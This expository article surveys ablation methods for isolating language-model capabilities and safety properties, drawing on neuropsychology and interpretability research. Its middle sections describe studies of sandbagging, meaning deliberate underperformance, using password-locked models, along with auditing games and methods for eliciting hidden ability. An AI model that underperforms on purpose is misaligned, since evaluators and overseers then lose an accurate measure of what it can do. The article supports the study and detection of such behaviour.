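# Isolating individual capabilities and safety properties of language models through ablation

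## What it means to isolate one property of a model

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. One network may do arithmetic, answer biology questions, write letters and refuse requests for help with a weapon, and researchers often want to study one of these behaviors separately. A common method is ablation, in which they remove part of the network, or replace its activity with an uninformative value, and observe what changes. The method comes from the study of brain damage, where scientists debated how to interpret such results long before language models existed.

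### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that handle text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). A stack of layers then revises these vectors, and a last step converts the final vector into a score for every token that could come next.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the flow of information between layers in terms that later work has widely adopted. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its results back. A layer does this twice, once in its attention half and once in its MLP half (short for multi-layer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward network). In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*,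 which omits some rescaling steps, layer $l$ computes

$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^{l} + h^{l}_{\text{attn}}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + h^{l}_{\text{ffn}}(x^{l,\text{mid}}),$$

where $x^{l}$ is the residual stream on entry and the two $h$ terms are the outputs of the attention and MLP halves. Since every contribution enters by addition, an experimenter can take one out and let the rest of the computation run on.

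The attention half consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. A head moves information from one token's residual stream to another's, for instance from a name to a later pronoun. The MLP half consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the residual stream, called its activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream. The fixed vectors are part of the model's weights, which are set during training and stay the same for every prompt. Activations are computed anew for each prompt. An ablation can target weights or activations. Zeroing weights changes the model for every input until they are restored, while replacing activations affects a single run.

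This architecture gives some reason to hope that properties can be isolated from each other, and some reason to doubt it. A residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, and a single head often works in only 64 or 128 of them, so two heads can write to separate regions and never interact. But Elhage and colleagues point out that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that could have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one, so they cannot each have their own dimension.

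Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset, such as sample conversations in which an assistant behaves well. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. All these stages usually adjust the same weights, and the standard procedure doesn't reserve separate weights for what the model learns in later stages.

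### Capabilities, safety properties and the terms for changing them

A capability is something a model is able to do, such as answer biology questions. A safety property is a tendency that makes harm more or less likely, such as refusing harmful requests. A change in one can look like a change in the other. A model that gives no useful answer about a virus may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and refuse. If a model stops giving useful answers after an ablation, that alone does not show whether the ablation changed its knowledge or its tendency to refuse.

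An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's internals or training, made to test a cause. Examples include ablation and fine-tuning a model to see what else changes. Specificity is the degree to which an intervention changes the target property and nothing else. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical treatment of such experiments, includes specificity in its definition of a successful ablation. For example, erasing the concept "dog" from an image-captioning model should spoil its captions for pictures containing dogs and leave its other behaviour unchanged. Nobody can check all other behaviour, so in practice specificity is measured against a list of tests. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) used a list covering 67 behaviours.

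Two properties of a model are entangled when they share internal structure, so that changing one tends to change the other. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025) uses the word slightly differently, to mean the side effects that occur when an intervention aimed at one safety behaviour shifts others. These side effects can be measured, but shared structure is only one explanation for them. An imprecise ablation that damages the whole model will also disturb many behaviours at once, whether or not they share internal structure.

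### Three claims behind the word "isolated"

Someone who reports having isolated a model's biology knowledge may be claiming any of three things. The first is that they can measure it separately, using a test whose scores depend on biology knowledge and not on, say, reading skill or willingness to answer. The second is that they can change it separately, using an intervention that raises or lowers biology knowledge without changing anything else. The third and most ambitious is that the model has separate machinery for it, such as a set of heads or neurons used only for biology knowledge.

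In psychology, Sternberg (1999) proposed dividing a mental process into parts that are separately modifiable, meaning that one experimental factor changes only part A and another changes only part B. Showing this directly requires what Sternberg calls pure measures, each of which reflects only one part. A claim that an ablation changed only one property of a model therefore depends on measuring that property separately. If a biology score also depends on reading skill, an ablation that lowers the score may have affected reading.

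However, showing that two properties can change separately does not show that they depend on separate mechanisms. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, gives the example of one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another who is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. An observer who knew nothing of anatomy might infer that the body has separate systems for digesting prawns and peanuts. In fact, one digestive system handles both, with subtle chemical differences in how it processes each.

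The same could hold in a transformer. Two tasks might use the same fifty layers and differ only in one head near the end. Ablating that head would remove the model's ability to do one task and leave the other intact, but the experimenter would learn almost nothing about how the model performs either. Sternberg's reasoning still holds in this case, because the head is a distinct part, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the head is the whole mechanism for the task.

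### Single and double dissociation

Researchers have been drawing conclusions of this sort from brain injuries for over a century. The simplest pattern is a single dissociation, in which damage to region A impairs task 1 and spares task 2. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber explained in 1955 that this pattern does not show that A serves only task 1. Damage to the temporal lobes can impair the ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch, yet both abilities may depend on the temporal lobes, with the visual one more easily disrupted. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, repeats an example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This is no reason to posit a separate system for rare words, because they are harder to read. Similarly, if an ablation ruins a model's advanced chemistry but spares its simple arithmetic, the chemistry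 may simply be harder.

Teuber asked for a double dissociation, in which damage to region A impairs only task 1 and damage to region B impairs only task 2. If task 1 were simply harder, damage to B should have impaired it too. In the textbook example, which *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* also uses, lesions in Broca's area impair the production of speech and lesions in Wernicke's area impair its comprehension.

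A good double dissociation can overturn a theory. In the dominant model of memory in the 1960s, information reached long-term memory through short-term memory. The patient HM fitted this model well enough, since after surgery HM could hold a string of digits in mind but could not commit new events to long-term memory. A later patient, KF, could repeat only the first of two digits but had normal long-term learning, which contradicted the model because it implied that such a poor short-term memory would impair long-term learning too. Together, the two cases moved opinion towards a model with a second route into long-term memory.

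Damage to a single system can produce what looks like a double dissociation if two tasks decline at different rates as the damage grows. Suppose that mild damage leaves a model scoring 95 per cent on arithmetic and 70 on translation, and that severe damage to the same system leaves it scoring 10 and 30. The mildly damaged model does better at arithmetic than at translation, and the severely damaged one does the opposite. Davies, following Shallice, guards against this mistake by comparing the two damaged models on each task. Here the mildly damaged model scores higher on both. A dissociation avoids this objection only if the results cross over, with one model scoring higher on arithmetic and the other on translation.

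Even a crossover does not prove that two tasks use separate machinery. If arithmetic and translation use the same two modules, but arithmetic depends more on one and translation more on the other, then partially damaging each module in turn will produce a crossover. Chater adds an example in which the crossover depends on backups. A healthy person uses the same legs and the same hand to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Injuring the right hand stops the person writing but not picking fruit, because the left hand can do the picking. Injuring the legs stops the person picking fruit but not writing, because they can write sitting down.

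Davies concludes that a double dissociation supports separate modules by making them the best available explanation, not by deductive proof. Chater is more sceptical of this inference in general, but allows that even a single dissociation can be strong evidence when a whole class of theories cannot reproduce it. In practice the two positions are close, because both judge a dissociation by the rival explanations it excludes.

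Neuropsychologists have to assume that HM and KF had similarly organised minds before their injuries, whereas an experimenter can damage two copies of one language model. Neuropsychologists also assume that damage only subtracts, leaving the undamaged parts to work as before, and this is harder to assume of language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing a song region disrupts singing at once, because it upsets circuits further along, while permanently destroying the region causes a deficit that soon passes. In language models too, later components sometimes compensate for a missing attention head.

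In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed weights in five small models and scored the resulting text for the symptoms of human language disorders. Because of such worries, they cautiously treat the pattern of errors after a lesion as the outcome of a controlled stress test rather than as the normal function of the part they removed.

### The microprocessor experiment

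All these cautions concern systems that nobody fully understands, so it is hard to tell how often a lesion study misleads. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) checked the standard methods of neuroscience by applying them to the MOS 6502, the chip family behind the Apple I and the Atari Video Game System. Engineers understand this chip at every level, from the single transistor to the flow of instructions. Jonas and Kording used a simulation of its 3,510 transistors that was accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and they treated the three games as three behaviours of an animal.

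The lesion study removed one transistor at a time and tested whether each of three games would still boot. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others, and some of these transistors were necessary for exactly one game. By the usual logic of lesion studies, those needed only for Donkey Kong would count as transistors specific to that game.

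Jonas and Kording call that finding grossly misleading. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happens to need at start-up and another does not, and they expect the pattern not to carry over to other games. The experiment correctly identified a causal effect, since Donkey Kong does not boot without that transistor. But showing on three tests that one behavior can change separately does not establish that it has separate machinery. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) finds the same faulty inference in a great many studies of AI systems, which locate a component with a causal effect and offer the location as an explanation.

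Transformers differ from the chip in ways that may limit the comparison. Almost half of the chip's transistors were needed for everything it ran, while large language models often still work after losing a single component, and training might produce specialised parts where an engineer would reuse general ones. Still, something close to the Donkey Kong transistor has turned up in language models. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes sets of attention heads whose removal made a model's answers resemble those of people with a given language disorder. The search for such sets ran separately on two tasks, one about the Cinderella story and one about a sandwich. Of the 18 sets compared, all of which worked on their own task, only one produced the same impairment on the other task. The other 17 look more like parts that one task happened to need than like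 the basis of a language function.

Jonas and Kording also suggest that the lesions might have been more informative if they could have made the chip perform a single function, the same arithmetic operation at every step. A game uses too much of the chip at once. Most benchmarks for language models have the same problem. Performance on a biology exam, for example, depends on reading, recall, reasoning and the habit of answering in the required format.

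### What people want isolation for

The kind of isolation needed depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon needs to measure that capability separately, so that refusals and any suspicion of being tested don't affect the score. The developer doesn't need to know where in the network the knowledge is stored.

Removing dangerous knowledge means changing it without changing the model's other knowledge, and one exam can't show that a developer has done this. The dangerous material should be gone under every phrasing and on every task that draws on it, while ordinary medicine and biology remain. Otherwise, the developer may only have made the model fail a particular test. Whether the dangerous knowledge had its own mechanism matters less here, although it is harder to remove if it shares one with other knowledge.

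The hardest question is whether a safeguard will still work after further training. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, and a customer then fine-tunes it on insurance claims. Siu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety weakened a model's handling of toxic content, its fairness and its overall safety. Testing the model before the customer fine-tunes it shows only whether the safeguard works now. To predict whether it will work afterward, the developer needs to know which parts of the network the refusals depend on and whether training on insurance claims will change them.

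## Defining the property and measuring it on its own

An ablation experiment compares a model's scores on a test before and after the change, so the result can be no clearer than the test. After an ablation, a model may get a biology question wrong because it lost the knowledge, because it is withholding it, or because it wrote a sensible paragraph when the scoring program accepts only a single letter. The test records the same wrong answer in all three cases, and adding more questions of the same kind does not help distinguish them.

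### Knowledge and willingness under harm pressure

A model can answer questions wrongly even when it knows the answers. In an experiment at Anthropic, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025, *Circuits Updates*) gave the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model 129 multiple-choice questions with two options each, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, an effect they call harm pressure. Guessing gives about 50 per cent, so anyone who saw only the second score would conclude that the model didn't know the subject.

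To find out what had changed, they examined the model's features. These are patterns of activity that a separately trained tool extracts, and researchers label each one by the text on which it occurs. One feature is normally active on the correct option. Certain attention heads respond to it and copy that option's letter to the point where the model answers. To do this, a head compares a query, computed at the current token, with a key, computed at each earlier token, and takes more from the tokens that match better.

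Despite the harmful sentence, the model usually still represented the right option as true. The correct-answer feature was weaker than before, but it was still more active on the right option in 93 per cent of cases. Goel and colleagues left the other 7 per cent for later work. The heads, however, now gave the two options similar attention, often slightly more to the wrong one. If a later layer had reversed the heads' choice, their attention would still have favoured the right option, so the interference had to occur at the heads themselves.

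Goel and colleagues traced the drop in accuracy to a feature they call "refuse and redirect", which in ordinary text is active when an assistant notices harm in a request and offers an alternative. Suppressing it brought accuracy back to 93 per cent. The feature lowered the heads' attention scores by interacting with features for harmful phrases. This interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of features. The feature had almost no direct interaction with the correct-answer feature.

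Suppressing a feature in the same way on every question cannot supply the answers, so the model must have had the knowledge all along. In that sense it lacked willingness, although the word may suggest more of a decision than the mechanism supports. A score near chance fits better with muddled attention than with reliably choosing the wrong option, which would produce a score close to zero.

Goel and colleagues call these results preliminary, and some remain unexplained. Suppressing the harm feature on the correct option did not consistently undo the effect, yet strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 per cent. The base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, scored 100 per cent even with the harmful sentences. Even so, the results show a risk for ablation studies, because someone who removed "refuse and redirect" and looked only at the scores under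 harm pressure could easily mistake the change for an improvement in knowledge.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

A drop in refusal after an ablation is similarly ambiguous. The model may no longer represent the request as harmful, or it may still do so and comply anyway. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to tell these cases apart.

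Chat models receive each request inside a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the user's last word. Zhao and colleagues recorded activations at the user's last word and at the last token of the template. The informative cases were harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. Activations for the accepted harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests at the user's last word, but closer to those for other accepted requests at the end of the template. Likewise, activations for the refused harmless requests were closer to those for other harmless requests at the first position and to those for other refused requests at the second. The activations therefore seem to reflect harmfulness at the user's last word and whether the model will accept or refuse at the end of the template.

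Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from these groups to compare with the refusal direction that earlier work had found. In Llama 2, they measured a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. However, adding either direction to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the refusal rate alone cannot distinguish them.

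They therefore designed a test in which the two directions should have opposite effects. The prompt describes a user's request and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. The model answers "No" for a request to make a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally leaves it at "No". This is good evidence that the directions do different things.

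This test is weaker evidence about what the refusal direction does, because "No" can mean that the request is harmless, but models also use the word when refusing. For a request to make a bomb, subtracting the harmfulness direction and adding the refusal direction both produce "No", presumably for different reasons. In the online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that a model that was really refusing would not answer the question at all. The researchers replied that their "refusal rate" in this test was the rate of "No" answers, and that the refusal direction may act shallowly, by eliciting refusal words. They added that without the instruction to choose between two words, the model sometimes declines and sometimes says something like "No".

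Later work mostly supports the separation. *HARC* (2026) found harmfulness and refusal separable both while a model reads the prompt and while it writes the response. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) examined diffusion language models, which fill in a masked response over several passes, and found a harm signal that persisted whether or not the model went on to refuse. But a tenth of the harmless requests that the model refused scored above 0.917 on the harm classifier, so the result does not establish that the signal reflects harmfulness alone. A researcher who uses such a signal to measure harmfulness should check it on harmless requests that the model refuses, because in those cases refusal occurs without harmfulness.

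### Testing whether an ability is absent or hidden

If a model fails a test under every prompt an evaluator tries, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may not have found the right prompt. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines three terms for this situation. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses a capability if it exhibits that capability under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. For translating French words, asking the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French dictionary in the prompt is not. A capability is hidden from an evaluator who does not know a prompt that brings it out.

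Under these definitions absence is hard to prove, so Greenblatt and colleagues built models in which they knew that the ability was present. They trained each model to imitate a strong model when a password appeared in the prompt and a weak model when it did not. In symbols, the training set is

$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x, y) : y \sim \pi^{\text{weak}}(x)\} \cup \{(\text{pwd}+x+\text{pwd},\, y) : y \sim \pi^{\text{strong}}(x)\},$$

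where $x$ is a problem, $y$ is the answer to imitate, and $\pi^{\text{weak}}$ and $\pi^{\text{strong}}$ are the two models. Performance with the password shows what the model can do. The researchers then tried to recover that performance without using the password.

Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single demonstration recovered most of it, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one subject often unlocked others. Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, worked only if the locked model already produced some good answers by chance.

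The password lets researchers check whether a locked model already had an ability before fine-tuning. Without a password, they can't easily tell whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it. The same uncertainty applies when a model recovers after an ablation, since it has no password to check. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a password lock may be simpler than the ways abilities are hidden in practice. In a toy experiment, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it through fine-tuning.

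The UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators used such locks in a blind trial of methods for detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models, two of them sandbaggers, and a second team tried to identify them. The second team classified one of the five correctly without training the models, and two of the five once it could train them. Training on one correct demonstration of a test restored full performance in both sandbaggers, though the team ran out of time to try this on one of them, and the result for that model came from later analysis. But some models that were not sandbagging improved too, one of them by 10 percentage points on a set of difficult science questions. Prompting was unreliable, and training the models not to refuse had no effect on the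 sandbaggers.

Automated judges did badly in the trial. One program that read the models' answers wrongly flagged a model as sandbagging, partly because the model's accuracy of 49.9 per cent looked like a deliberate attempt to seem average. The human investigators were also wrongly suspicious of a model that was only a copy of their trusted reference model, padded with layers that did nothing, because they expected it to perform better.

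Newer work recovers hidden abilities by changing a model's activations without changing its weights. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the withheld performance in eleven password-locked models, while changes along a random direction recovered nothing. They also tested a model with an added defence that disrupts its internal activity when the password is missing. They recovered 89 per cent of the gap when they scored the answer letter the model rated most likely, but 35 per cent when the model wrote freely and its text had to be coherent, so a multiple-choice score alone would have greatly overstated the recovery.

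Internal measures of withholding also have limits. Le and colleagues found a direction that detected withholding almost perfectly across subjects but failed when the withholding was produced by a different method. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites similar problems with classifiers trained on activations, which vary by model and generalise poorly across types of deception. One sensible response is to test a measure on several kinds of lock. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) uses four kinds across 48 models and compares each model's honest and locked conditions.

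### Safety scores that track general ability

A test can also have a safety label and mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined how often this happens. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and common sense, and put each benchmark on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. If $B$ is the table of scores, with a row for each model, and $PC_1$ is the list of weights, then model $i$ has the capability score

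$$\text{Capabilities Score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i .$$

This single number accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation among the chat models. Ren and colleagues then calculated its Spearman correlation with each safety benchmark. The correlation is 1 if the two rank the models identically and −1 if they rank them in opposite order. On every safety benchmark, a higher score meant a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
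|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get around refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids unethical behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
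| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks hazardous biology knowledge | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 0.4 as low, including negative values, because they worry about developers presenting a more capable model as a safer one. For isolating a property, a strong negative correlation matters as much as a strong positive one. A model gets a better WMDP score by answering fewer knowledge questions correctly, so an ablation that damaged its general ability would probably improve the score.

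The table suggests that tests of moral knowledge track capability and tests of moral behaviour do not, but Ren and colleagues advise measuring the correlation each time and not relying on such distinctions. Their clearest case is calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure, is the sum of two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p_c - c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[p_c(1 - p_c)\big],$$

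where $c$ is the model's stated confidence and $p_c$ is how often it is right at that confidence. The first term measures calibration. The second shrinks as a model becomes reliably accurate. A model that is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated and gets 0.24. One that is 95 per cent confident and right 95 per cent of the time is equally well calibrated and gets 0.0475, which is better because lower is better. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, and a measure based on the first term alone had one of 0.201.

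Researchers could hold the model constant and compare it only with altered versions of itself. Ren and colleagues accept that this may work for the Brier score, but say that researchers have often abandoned such norms once a benchmark became popular. Ablation studies do hold the starting model constant, but the ablation may itself reduce general ability, which would confound the comparison again.

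The correlations also depend on which models a study includes. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and scores on a misalignment benchmark in 21 models. With the set expanded to 40 models, the correlation was −0.16, though its uncertainty range still included −0.45. The sign of the correlation varied within individual organisations, so some of the pattern across models may reflect differences between developers. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality.

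Low correlation with capability does not show that a test measures the intended safety property. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that capability tests with the same label ranked models similarly, whereas tests that shared the label "refusal" or "bias" often ranked them differently. The tests may still be good, since refusal may be several properties. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the data from Ren and colleagues and found little correlation among most of the benchmarks that do not track capability, apart from three jailbreak tests. A study should therefore name the behaviour it measured, because "safety fell after the ablation" is too vague to interpret.

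### A checklist for the measure

Researchers can settle most of these matters before they remove anything from the model.

1. Write down the target measure and what would count as a change in it. For biology knowledge, this could be accuracy on questions that the intact model answers willingly, asked in several phrasings. Check that the scores leave room to move. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, 11 of 22 models refused every request on one jailbreak test, which therefore could not rank them.

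2. Choose nearby measures that should not move, and say in advance how much movement is acceptable. For biology knowledge these include reading comprehension, chemistry, general ability and the refusal rate on harmless questions. For refusal, they include the model's judgement of whether a request is harmful. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) argues for reading safety scores alongside capability in fine-tuned models, and the same reasoning applies after an ablation.

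3. Check the format. Ask some of the questions both as multiple choice and as free text, and count refusals, unreadable answers and incoherent text separately from wrong answers. If the choice-letter score and the free-text score disagree, report both.

4. Test the judge against human labels. Have people label a sample of answers without knowing which version of the model wrote them, and compare their labels with those of the program that does the scoring. Agreement between two automated judges is not enough, because they may make the same mistakes. Report the judge's error rate separately for the intact and the ablated model, since a judge that works well on normal text may fail on the odd text that a damaged model produces.

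## Choosing what to remove and what to put in its place

Once researchers have a measure, they must decide which part of the model to remove and what to put in its place. A replacement is necessary because the later layers compute on numerical input, and even setting the removed part's output to zero gives them a specific input.

### The units and what each one assumes

Attention heads are a convenient unit because the architecture already separates them. An experimenter replaces a head's output before it is added to the residual stream, at every token or only at chosen ones. GPT-2 small, a much-studied model from 2019, has 144 heads, few enough to test one by one. Attributing the result to one property assumes that the head has a single function, or at least that its other functions don't affect the behaviours under study. A test on one kind of prompt cannot confirm this, because the head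 may do something different on another kind.

Neurons are a much finer unit. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a context-gated steering vector. Researchers add a steering vector to a model's activations to push its behaviour in one direction, and a neuron adds its own fixed vector only in certain contexts. Researchers who ablate neurons assume that the property of interest corresponds to individual neurons or a small set of them.

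One reason to expect some alignment in the MLP half of a layer is that an MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes the neurons special among the possible directions in that space (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition*). The residual stream has no such special axes. Someone could apply a random invertible transformation to its coordinates, undo it in the weights that follow, and get a model that behaves identically. So there is little reason to think that any single coordinate of the stream means anything by itself.

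Researchers who ablate something in the residual stream therefore usually choose a direction. To find one for sentiment, they might subtract the average activation on negative film reviews from the average on positive ones. This assumes that sentiment varies along a single line that is the same in every prompt. If part of the information lies elsewhere, it will survive the ablation. The subtraction also picks up any other difference between the two sets of reviews. If the positive ones are longer, the direction will partly represent length.

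A sparse autoencoder finds many directions at once without labelled examples. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a long list:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, f_j .$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, the $f_j$ are the directions on the list, and $a_j(x)$ is the amount of direction $j$ in the activation $x$. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the use of many entries, so almost all the amounts are zero for any one token. Each entry is called a feature, and the list usually has many more features than $x$ has dimensions. To ablate feature $j$, an experimenter subtracts $a_j(x) f_j$ from $x$. This is safer than replacing $x$ with the whole reconstruction, which would also remove everything the autoencoder failed to capture.

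According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), autoencoders have recovered millions of features, many of which are much closer to having a single meaning than individual neurons are, and some of which have been shown to affect behaviour. The method assumes that activations are sums of a few meaningful parts and that training has found the right parts. The usual summary scores often cannot show whether a feature reflects something the model learned to compute, so each feature in an ablation study needs its own causal test.

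Another approach divides the weights. Any weight matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, each of which responds to its input along one direction and writes its output along one direction. Since the same matrix can be split in many ways, a method needs some principle for choosing a split. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) looks for pieces that matter only on some inputs, so that ablating them on other inputs has little effect on the output. It includes a test on a toy network whose correct division is known in advance, with one rank-one piece for each input feature. Ablating such pieces in a large model assumes that its mechanisms divide in the same way.

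Developers can also remove the training data that teaches an ability and train the model again. This avoids the problem of choosing a replacement value, because the second model learns from the start to work without the missing material. But each comparison requires another training run, and developers have to find all the documents that teach the ability, including those that teach it indirectly. The two models must also be alike in other respects, which is hard to guarantee because training runs differ by chance. Even then, the comparison doesn't show which components of the original model held the ability.

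### Whether neurons are a good unit

For several years, many researchers thought neurons were a poor choice of what to remove, largely because of superposition. A layer with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. The layer could therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, though with some interference, where one active feature looks like slight activity in others. If most features are absent most of the time, this interference is rare and does little harm.

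Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in very small networks. They trained one to represent five features, some more important than others, in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. No two of those directions are at right angles, so ablating any one would disturb the other four.

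If large models do the same among their neurons, a single neuron will respond to several unrelated features, and removing this "polysemantic" neuron would damage several things at once. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. This was a main reason for building sparse autoencoders. Elhage and colleagues had warned that it was very unclear how far their toy results applied to real networks.

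In October 2026 Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence, including some of Cammarata's own. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a circuit in an image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer had seemed interpretable, but after architectural improvements that didn't change the model's size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them were easy to interpret.

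Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job. Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative signs of its activation. Another 7 per cent or so of poles have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, so the methods clearly matter a lot. Cammarata acknowledges that the new figures also depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as one job.

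On this account, much of the remaining mixture comes from neurons that start with one meaning and add related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The texts that activate such a neuron could look arbitrary to someone who hadn't followed its training.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic reached a compatible result by examining what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. They report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active in prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to mix two unrelated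 subjects if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it adds "John" to the residual stream.

That neuron also shows why a clean neuron may still be a poor unit for isolating a capability. Ablating it to remove the model's knowledge of password-cracking tools would also remove some of the model's support for "John" in answers about the Bible, because the neuron's one concept belongs to more than one body of knowledge. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally have meanings related to the fact.

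*How Language Models Make Analogies* (2026) found similar evidence in one layer of Qwen3.8-27B. Few neurons belonged mainly to one topic, one language or one abstract pattern, such as a tipping point. Most contributed to several, and the set of active neurons distinguished a pattern from the topic in which it appeared. This is consistent with the John neuron if topics and concepts are different things. A study of biology knowledge is a study of a topic.

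The evidence on how many neurons a behaviour needs is also mixed. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had one role or one that far outweighed the others, though some were genuinely polysemantic. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features.

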